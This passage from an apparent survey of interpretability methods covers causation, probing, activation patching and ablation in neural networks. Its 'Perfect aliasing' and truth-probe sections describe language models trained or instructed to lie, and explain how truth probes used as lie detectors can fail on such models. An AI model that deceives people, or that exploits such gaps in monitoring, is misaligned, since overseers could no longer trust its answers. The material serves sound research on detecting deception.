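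In 2005, Halpern and Pearl proposed another definition. Roughly, it lets one hold other variables at chosen values, within limits, before testing whether the effect depends on the candidate cause. If Billy doesn't throw his rock, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. For a network, this suggests ablating one component while another is already disabled.

It is hard to know which other component to disable. Pythia-1b, for example, has 128 heads, which form 8,128 pairs and more than 340,000 sets of three. Mueller accepts that testing every combination is not feasible and suggests greedy searches as a compromise. He argues that even a few missed components matter, because if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablations will systematically miss those kinds.

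### Paths that cancel

The boulder both endangers the hiker and prompts the ducking, and the two effects cancel. The same can happen with numbers. Suppose an early component has output s, a later one computes m = 2s, and the behaviour is

z = −6s + 3m

Substituting for m gives z = −6s + 6s = 0, so changing s has no effect on z, although z depends on s through two strong routes. Holding m fixed reveals the direct route, because z then falls by 6 for each unit added to s.

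Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines developed methods for inferring causal structure from data. These methods assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the causal structure and none from paths that happen to cancel. Exact cancellation would be very unlikely if the coefficients were arbitrary, but training doesn't set them arbitrarily. An experiment with limited sensitivity also can't distinguish exact cancellation from near cancellation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a possible case in which one component affects the output directly while a second reads from the first and boosts or cancels its signal. They recommend separating the routes with path patching, which lets a patch reach only one chosen later component.

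A component may also matter to an intermediate step without having a measurable effect on the final output. Earlier work on how Pythia-70M, a smaller relative of pythia-1b, continues a numbered list found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but found nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search for components that affected the feature's activation instead of the final output. This search found a chain from detectors of particular numbers in the first layer, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. The original search had given a null result for these components, which help to build the feature, because it kept only components that affected the output.

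### A network with two copies

A very small network shows how the same component can pass one test and fail another. The network receives a single bit, y, stores two copies of it, a and b, and returns y. It can compute its output from a alone, b alone, a OR b (1 if at least one copy is 1), a AND b (1 only if both are), or neither copy, because a third route carries y to the output. All five versions return the right answer for both inputs.

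| Output reads | Decode y from a | Set a to 0 when y = 1 | Set both copies to 0 when y = 1 | Set a to 1 when y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | Succeeds | Output changes to 0 | Output changes to 0 | Output changes to 1 |
| b alone | Succeeds | No change | Output changes to 0 | No change |
| a OR b | Succeeds | No change | Output changes to 0 | Output changes to 1 |
| a AND b | Succeeds | Output changes to 0 | Output changes to 0 | No change |
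| Neither | Succeeds | No change | No change | No change |

The probe succeeds on all five versions, so it can't tell them apart. The three edits together can, since no two versions have the same pattern of results. Zeroing both copies distinguishes a network that reads b alone from one that reads neither.

If a and b are both 1, ablating a changes the output of AND but not of OR, since b is still 1. Steering a up to 1 when both are 0 has the opposite result, because OR needs only one copy to be 1 and AND needs both. OR outputs 0 only if both copies are 0, so it behaves like an AND with respect to zeros. In the OR network, an output of 1 is therefore overdetermined when both copies are 1, while an output of 0 depends on each copy, so whether an ablation has an effect depends on which input the researcher starts from.

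Under Lewis's simple test, the OR network doesn't rely on a when y = 1. Woodward's definition counts a as a direct cause, because changing a changes the output while b stays at 0. Steering a when y = 0 tests this. If the OR network counts as relying on a, then three of the five versions rely on it, and the probability of reliance is 60% if all five are equally likely beforehand. The single ablation and steering each detect reliance in two of the three cases, and neither gives a false positive. A null result from ablation lowers the probability of reliance to 33%, and null results from both lower it to zero. The successful probe leaves it at 60%.

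A real network would give less tidy results. The copies always agree in normal operation, so a = 0 with b = 1 never occurs unless somebody edits one of them. Both single-copy edits therefore put the network off-distribution, even though 0 and 1 are each ordinary values for a. In this example the wiring still determines the output, but in a trained model, later layers may respond to an unfamiliar combination in ways that have little to do with how they normally work.

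### Patching in two directions

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for activation patching. Researchers choose a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. In noising, they copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and see what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, they copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted one and see what restores it. If y = 1 is the clean input, setting a to 0 is noising and setting a to 1 is denoising. Noising one component at a time finds the members of an AND and misses those of an OR, while denoising does the opposite.

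Noising can be treated as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither implies the other. In an invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words into a prediction. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the word embeddings are all necessary. Denoising restores the behaviour only at the neuron, because neither the head's output nor the embedding of "Peace" is enough without the other. A researcher who used only denoising might wrongly conclude that the head was irrelevant, because the activation copied into the neuron came from a clean run in which the head had already copied "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".

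Mueller extends the advice to experiments without matched prompts. The experimenter ablates a component when it is active, injects a high activation when it isn't, and counts the component as a cause if either intervention changes the behaviour in the expected way. In the two-copy network, this rule finds every case of reliance. In a large model, it also gives each component two chances of a false positive, and the injection may change the behaviour through a pathway that is normally dormant.

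Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement between noising and denoising to classify connections. They add a third arrangement, the ADDER, in which components contribute separate amounts to a sum. Either direction can detect both members of an ADDER, so connections that appear under noising but not under denoising belong to an AND. Most existing methods for finding circuits use noising, and the fastest of them, which estimate effects from gradients, miss both sides of an OR. When the researchers applied their combined method to language models, they found that ORs typically linked backup paths for the same function, while ANDs often connected paths for different functions that were all needed.

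It is less clear how often this matters in large models. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, which leaves each one detectable. The ORs that Chen and colleagues found make redundancy look more common, but they don't settle the point, because a backup that takes over only after an ablation gives the same pair of results as two components that are always active together. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to ablate the first component and check whether the second one's output changes.

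## What does a probe's success or failure show about use?

Experiments since 2019 suggest that probes regularly succeed on properties a model doesn't rely on and fail on properties it does rely on, which limits how much a probe's result can show about reliance.

### Why probes can read unused properties

A probe for a property can succeed by reading something correlated with that property. Suppose a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets encodes only sentiment, and that women wrote 90% of the positive tweets and men wrote 90% of the negative ones. A probe for the author's gender will then be right 90% of the time by reading sentiment.

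A probe may use such correlates even when the activations encode the property itself perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for probes whose training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example. In an invented example, the first entry of an activation encodes gender and the second encodes sentiment. The training examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1) for women, and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) for men. A probe that uses only the sign of the first entry is always right, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two entries is also always right, but its margin is √2, or about 1.41, so training produces that probe instead. Adding sentiment widens the margin because sentiment predicts gender correctly for the examples closest to the first probe's boundary.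 The same condition is enough in the general proof.

Activations also contain information about the input that the network doesn't need. It stays in the residual stream because training often puts little pressure on the network to delete it.

Finally, a large probe can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The probe's success would then reflect its capacity more than anything the model had computed.

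### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this last effect. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model ELMo. For a control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these random tags in training, so a probe had to memorise them.

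| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained only 0.1 points over the linear one on real tags, but 21.6 points on random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

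Considering the gap can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identities are easier to read from the first layer and that probes on that layer use them more. A linear probe on an untrained network was nearly as accurate, at 96.3%.

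Control tasks rest on the assumption that accuracy on random tags reflects the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, even though other tests in the paper suggested that the probe itself contributed unusually little. The random tag depends on the word's identity, which activations usually encode, so success on the control partly reflects the activations too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes bits for the probe as well as for its errors, so memorising labels increases it, and researchers don't have to tune the probe's size to get a sensible answer.

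Control tasks are still useful for catching mistakes. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained probes to name the typical colour of an object from the activations of six language models. The right colour was among the probes' top ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels managed 88–99%. There are few common colours, so a probe can do well without reading anything about the object. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions did so more often, so a probe could also do well by picking up on position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes did better than this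 control.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, treats a large gap in probe accuracy between the real and control tasks as a sign that the activations encode the property. But a control task rules out only one explanation for a probe's success. The gap can easily be large when the property is just correlated with something else or left over from the input.

### Properties that the task never needed

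In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the task, every training sentence had its main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help the network decide. In two other versions, every subject or every object was singular. They then trained probes on sentences in which the property did vary, and compared the results with those for networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

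The table shows results for one of the networks, a bidirectional LSTM, which is an older design that reads a sentence in both directions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Probe accuracy after ordinary training | Probe accuracy after training with the property constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Number of the subject | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| Number of the object | 76.11% | 75.48% |

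They tried four networks, and the largest fall in any of the twelve comparisons was 2.6 points.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's input. The researchers took these from another model trained on a large collection of text. When they started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40% in the same network. Even then, holding tense constant during training made little difference to its accuracy. In another experiment, networks had to compare the first letters of two artificial strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

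These experiments show that networks can encode properties that don't help with their task. They are weaker evidence that a probe can't distinguish used properties from unused ones, because nobody showed that the networks with ordinary training relied on tense.

*Refit the Probe* addresses this gap with an experiment on four-layer transformers that all read the same sequences of nested brackets, of two types. One group learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and another learned to predict only how many brackets were open. In the third layer, a probe for the bracket type was 96.1% accurate on the first group and 54.3% accurate on the second, where 50% is chance. In these small models, the probe's success was therefore a good sign that the task required the property. The difference did not reappear in models with 1.4 billion parameters that had been pretrained on large amounts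 of text. In one of them, a probe could read the bracket type with 86% accuracy before the model had any training on the bracket task. Pretraining may have had the same effect as the ready-made word embeddings had in the older networks.

A probe can find the right answer even on runs where the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a task in which the model had to choose one of several values in its prompt. When it chose the wrong value, a linear probe on the last layer still identified the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The paper describes the right value as present but not used, but the value may have influenced the output and been outweighed by something else.

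It is similarly hard to tell whether the models in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) use the information that probes find in them. The models were two-layer transformers trained to close brackets correctly. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, yet deleting the corresponding directions from the residual stream had almost no effect. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random connection. But further edits, to the vectors from which the model computes its attention weights, suggested that attention does use the directions for depth and distance. Those directions may be part of how the model finds the matching bracket, even though it can do so without them.

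### Features that a truth probe reads

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a truth probe's signal affect a model's answers. They gave factual statements to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it preferred "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction in layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

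They then broke the activations into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. This list had 16,384 features. The researchers ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how much a small change in each would alter the model's preference for "True". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one. Finally, they ablated different sets:

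| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's scores | 17.6% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest effect according to small changes | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing a feature that aligns closely with a probe does little if the feature is seldom active. The set in the second row takes activity into account, and removing it changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. The paper's title therefore overstates its results. The direction that the probe read did affect the answers, but the attempt to identify the responsible features from the probe's weights alone failed.

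It is less clear that these features carry truth. Before any ablation, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 test statements. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 86 of those answers to "False" and 4 of the other 90 to "True". Removing features that only made the answer "True" more likely could produce the same pattern. The experiment also covers only one layer of one model.

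### Information that a probe can use

A model can't use information that isn't there, which is the argument for taking a failed probe seriously. Ravichander and colleagues wrote of probing that "a negative result here can be more meaningful than a positive one". But a failed probe shows only that probes of its kind couldn't extract the property from the data they had.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. Let X be an activation, Y a property, and V a family of probes. Each probe f in the family assigns a probability f(Y | X) to the true value of the property. Then

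H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) that any probe in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss the family can achieve without access to the activation X. The usable information, I_V, is the number of bits by which access to X lowers that minimum.

If the family V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a smaller family, it can be much lower. Suppose an activation has two entries, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the property is whether they differ. The best linear probe always gives a probability of 50%, so the information usable by linear probes is 0 bits. Probes with a hidden layer can compute whether the entries differ, so the information usable by them is 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational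 Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about any property that a network encodes in a highly nonlinear way.

Processing an activation can never increase its mutual information with a property, but it can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but someone who can't break the code can use almost none of it until the message is decrypted. Similarly, a network's later layers can make information usable that a probe couldn't extract from an earlier activation.

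### Can a model use what no probe can read?

If an activation is statistically independent of a property, no later layer can recover the property from that activation alone. But researchers always test a particular family of probes, and a failure rules out use by later layers only if that family includes whatever those layers can compute. An activation in the fifth layer of pythia-1b is followed by eleven more layers of attention and feed-forward blocks, and a linear probe covers only a small part of what they can compute.

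More powerful probes are sometimes more accurate than linear ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than comparable linear probes in several languages. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe with a hidden layer was better than a linear one at predicting which word each word depends on (92.3% against 89.0%). It was also much better at their control task, so some of the improvement may have come from memorisation.

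Nadaf compared three kinds of decoder on 72 combinations of model and task, such as naming a country's capital. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's own final step to an earlier activation and checks which words score highest. In 61 combinations, it ranked the right answer among the top ten words more than 10% of the time. Adding a learned correction for each layer added one combination, and a probe with a hidden layer added five more. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose from 5.6% with the logit lens to 39.6% with the probe. A researcher using only the simpler decoders would have wrongly concluded that these activations contained no information about the answer.

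In the last five combinations, every decoder failed. Yet Nadaf got the model to give the right answer in 46–90% of cases by steering it with a vector derived from prompts with worked examples. This doesn't show that the model used an answer that no probe could read, because the decoders read activations from runs without steering or examples, in which the model may never have computed the answer. The steering vector may have made it perform the right task, and later layers could then have worked out the answer. Nadaf also concludes that these vectors act more like instructions than answers. In addition, three of the five combinations come from the colour task, in which shuffled labels already produced scores of 88–99%, so a real signal could not have raised the score much.

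Even a probe of unlimited power can fail on a single activation if the model combines that activation with others. Suppose one position holds a random bit r, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and another holds r when a certain property is absent and 1 − r when it is present. Each bit by itself is independent of the property, so no probe can read the property from either position alone. A later layer can recover it exactly by checking whether the bits differ. Flipping either bit would then reverse the result, so the model would rely on both positions even though probes fail at each.

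### The transformer that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports a similar mismatch in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles in simple images. The model divides each image into patches and represents each patch with a token. It computes its answer from an extra token, called CLS. After training, it counted between one and ten objects without error.

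The researchers took an image with two objects, A and B, and made a copy without B. They ran the model on the copy but replaced the activation for A with the one from the original image. A looks the same in both images, so if the activation described only A, the model's count should have stayed at 1. In the middle layers, the patch changed the count to 2. The reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1.

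Linear probes could read the count from the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where patching those positions had no effect. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

The patch may have carried something other than the total count, so its effect doesn't show that the model relied on a count that probes couldn't read. If it carried the total, a patch from an image with three objects should have been able to change an answer of 1 to 3. When the researchers patched the activation of a rectangle in this way, the answer rose only to 2. A patch from an image with four objects also gave 2. Adding the activation of one square raised this to 3 in some layers, but adding the activations of two squares never produced 4. The activations may instead have indicated that there were other objects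 elsewhere, or carried partial counts that later layers combined. A probe for the total would probably do badly in either case.

The probes were also fairly weak tests. They were linear, read one token at a time, and were trained on 750 images, while the activations had 768 entries. A better probe might have found more in the middle layers.

Once attention stops moving information to the CLS token, the other tokens can no longer affect the output, which explains the null results in the final layers. Changing those tokens in the last layer's output could not affect the answer, whatever they contained. The model may still have used some of the same information in earlier layers.

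### Perfect aliasing

A probe can also mislead because its training data didn't determine which property it learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) investigates this problem in truth probes, which researchers have proposed as lie detectors. For example, a below-chance score on a deceptive model may make it seem that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu's experiments used a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then someone claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the prompt also specifies a letter for each answer, and the letters change on every trial so that a letter doesn't always mean the same bit.

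| Who asks | Secret bit | Truth label | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on trials with allies, because the model is honest in those trials. The truth and the prescribed answer are the same on all of them, so a probe for the prescribed answer would have the same training data and labels, and would be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between the labels perfect aliasing. The training data can't show which of the two properties the probe will follow when they differ.

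On trials with rivals, the labels are opposites, which leads to an exact relationship between the probe's two AUROCs. Let s be the probe's score, let x₁ be a random rival trial on which the bit is 1, and let x₀ be one on which it is 0. Counting ties as half,

AUROC for truth = P(s(x₁) > s(x₀))

For the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the trials on which the bit is 0, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s(x₀) > s(x₁)) = 1 − AUROC for truth

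The two therefore add up to one for any model and any scores. The probe is worse than chance at detecting truth exactly when it is better than chance at detecting the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every trial tested. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe had therefore ranked the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse, whereas missing information would have given an AUROC of about 0.5.

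The same contrast appeared in all five setups where reward training produced a model that lied to rivals almost every time. Probes trained on allies scored at most 0.056, and probes trained on both scored 1.000. But the argument from the labels doesn't imply that a probe trained on allies must always fail this way. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and for those models the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

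Testing a probe on additional honest trials doesn't solve the problem. With one version of the instructions for Llama-3.1-8B, two probes each correctly classified every new trial with an ally, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same trials with rivals.

The probe trained on both allies and rivals had 700 training examples, and the other had about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them with equal amounts of data, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Training on both also requires examples of deception with known answers, and someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving may not have them.

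A more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be reading a leftover copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers under a stated rule. In a Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive but not trained with rewards, the probe trained on both allies and rivals stayed at chance until after layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which is evidence that it read something the model had computed. But the contrast between the probes was much weaker in this version. In a repeat of the experiment, the probe trained on allies fell only to 0.374 at one late layer, and the model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials. Three attempts to train a model to deceive rivals about a bit it had to infer all failed.

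The results also don't show that the model relied on the direction the successful probe found. Jayabahu added that direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied, in amounts up to 1.35 times the typical length of an activation, and at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a truth probe can score far below chance while the true answer remains easy to decode.

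### When each outcome is informative

A probe's success is good evidence that a property is present if the probe beats a suitable control task and its test data separate the property from likely correlates. For a truth probe, the test data need to include trials where the true answer differs from the expected one. These checks provide little evidence about whether the model relies on the property, because they don't estimate how often the probe would succeed on a property the model didn't need. A researcher can estimate that rate by training similar models on tasks that do and don't require the property, as in the bracket experiment. If the probe succeeds on both groups, as it may when the models are pretrained, its success has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is therefore little evidence of reliance.

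A probe's failure is good evidence that a property is absent only if the probe would probably have found the property had it been there. The probe should have enough training data and succeed in a positive control, such as another layer where the property is known to be present. Researchers also need to try more flexible probes and consider whether the model might combine several positions or use a related quantity, such as a partial count. A score well below chance shows that the activations do contain related information, so it should not be counted as a failure.

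Even a linear probe's failure can be decisive at the very end of a language model. The model rescales its last activation, then computes each word's score as a linear function of the result. The difference between its scores for "are" and "is" is therefore also a linear function of the rescaled activation, and so is a linear probe. If no linear probe on that activation can distinguish singular subjects from plural ones, the score difference can't either, and the model isn't using the subject's number to choose between those verbs. The same failure in the middle of the network would leave the question open, because the later layers can compute much more than a linear function.

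## If removing a component changes behaviour, was the model relying on it?

Ablation tests reliance more directly than probing does. If performance drops when researchers replace a component's output, the natural conclusion is that the model relied on that component. But there are other possible explanations:

- The replacement value may push later layers off-distribution, so that they fail at work that never depended on the component.
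- The code may have removed something other than the component.
- The network may be so sensitive at that point that any change of the same size would do similar damage.
- Every task may pass through the component. The model then does rely on it, but the drop reveals little about the task under study.

### What to put in the component's place

A component always outputs something, so removing it means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value affects what the experiment tests. In an invented example, a head writes 9 along some direction when the subject is singular and 11 when it is plural, and a later neuron subtracts 10 to get −1 or +1.

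| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers | What the neuron computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How well does the model do if the head writes nothing? | −10 |
| Mean | The head's average output, 10 | How well does it do if the head writes its average whatever the input? | 0 |
| Resample | The head's output on another input, 9 or 11 | How well does it do if the head's output comes from an unrelated input? | −1 or +1, whatever the subject |
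| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | How well could it do with no information from the head? | Close to 0, if singular and plural subjects are equally common |

Zero ablation removes the information about grammatical number, but it also removes the constant 10 that the neuron depends on, which makes the neuron's result ten times larger than any it normally produces. Mean ablation avoids this, but the head never writes 10, and a more complicated neuron might respond badly to it. Resampling uses only values that the head does write, but half the time it gives the later layers a plural value for a singular subject, or the reverse. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut a model down to the parts needed for one task, and had to keep more components when it replaced the outputs of the rest with zeros than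 when it replaced them with averages.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one or gives them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, M(x, a) its output when the component's value is fixed at a, and L a measure of how far apart the two outputs are. The damage done by a is

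Δ(a) = the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's inputs

Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the value a* that minimises the damage, Δ(a). Zero, mean and resample ablation choose their replacement values without regard to the current input, so the damage each does is the average of Δ(a) over the values it uses. That average can't be lower than the minimum, Δ(a*). Like optimal ablation, these methods delete all the information the component carried about the input, so any damage beyond Δ(a*) must come from spoofing.

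Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. For a typical component, most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking produced by patching from a matched prompt with different names (a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation).

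An optimal constant can still encode part of the answer. If 90% of the test sentences had plural subjects, a constant that encoded "plural" would reduce performance only slightly, and the head would look less important than it is. Balancing the answers in the test set reduces this problem.

### A cut in the wrong place

Errors in code can also produce convincing results. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes an easy mistake to make. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 12 heads, and each head outputs 64 numbers. The attention block joins these into a list of 768, multiplies the list by a matrix that mixes the heads together, and adds the result to the residual stream. To ablate one head, the code has to zero its 64 numbers before the mixing. Huang found existing code that zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers after the mixing, which removes a little of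 every head's contribution and leaves most of the intended head's contribution in place.

Huang compared the two versions of the code on a copying task. The prompt contained four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057. None of the five heads that the faulty code ranked as most important were in the correct code's top five. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

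The result also depends on the measure. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0.0% of a set of additions. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it couldn't have shown whether removing a component made addition worse. On copying, accuracy can show a large loss but may miss a smaller one. The right word's average log-probability was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%, and that could drop considerably before another word became more likely. Huang therefore measured log-probability, in units called nats.

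Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples, then measured their effects on another 100 so that luck in the selection couldn't inflate the result. As matched controls, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads.

| Heads ablated one at a time | Average fall in log-probability on copying |
|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 nats |
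| Random heads | 0.029 nats |
| Other heads in the same layers | 0.051 nats |

A fall of 0.412 nats reduces the probability of the right word by about a third. None of the 2,000 control sets had an average effect that large.

The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums in the addition task by about 0.27 nats. The drops on the two tasks differed by 0.139 nats, which was not significantly more than for random sets of heads (p = 0.078). In a larger repeat with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The heads may do something that both tasks need. Addition is also a poor comparison, because a model that never adds correctly has no addition ability for ablation to remove. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001). Huang used only zero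 ablation, so some of the effect in both models may have been off-distribution damage.

### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity on a larger scale, using five models of up to four billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every head and feed-forward block affected the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components they kept for at least half of its examples. They zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they zeroed the same number of heads and blocks, chosen at random from outside the circuit.

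Ablating the circuit clearly did more harm than the control on every task except Boolean logic. Li and Subramani then ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on the other tasks. They used two methods of estimating importance throughout, and repeated the experiments with individual neurons instead of whole components.

| Circuit made of | Method of estimating importance | Share of one example's circuit also in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another's |
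|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Under the first method, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Mean ablation gave similar differences for heads and blocks (1.6 and 6.9 points), so replacing activations with zero doesn't explain the result. The circuits overlapped, with 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B belonging to the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were feed-forward blocks and three were heads, one of which attended mainly to the marker that opens the text.

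Llama does rely on these blocks when it adds, but calling them its addition circuit would be misleading, because tests on other tasks showed that they aren't specific to addition. The random control couldn't show this because it drew only on components outside the circuit, which the selection had already found to be less important. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but so few neurons recurred across examples that they are little help in explaining how a model does the task in general.

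### Changes of the same size

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, asked whether the damage from ablating a block comes from losing what the block computed or just from disturbing the network at that point. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the parts of an image as a sequence. Mean ablation replaces a block's output x with the block's average output, which is the same as adding the average minus x. The matched control adds the same numbers to x in a shuffled order.

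Suppose a component's output is (3, 1) and its average output is (1, 1). Mean ablation adds (−2, 0), which gives (1, 1). The control adds (0, −2), which gives (3, −1). Both changes are the same size and are made at the same place in the model, but the control leaves the first entry at its unusual value of 3.

Kousar and Zia tested all 12 blocks of the smallest MambaVision on 50,000 images, with ten shuffles per block. The most damaging single ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but its control lowered it by about 1.3. Averaged over the blocks, the ablations did 0.016 points less damage than the controls, with a 90% interval from 0.044 less to 0.016 more. Ranking the blocks by ablation damage would therefore mostly have shown how sensitive the network is at different points.

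As positive controls, they ran the same test on two classifiers that use only attention. Some real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than their controls in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T, so the test can detect a difference. But ablating a block did less damage on average in MambaVision (0.34 points) than in DeiT-Small (2.10) or Swin-T (1.66), which left less room for a difference. As a share of the total damage, the part that depended on a block's content was about as large in MambaVision as in Swin-T.

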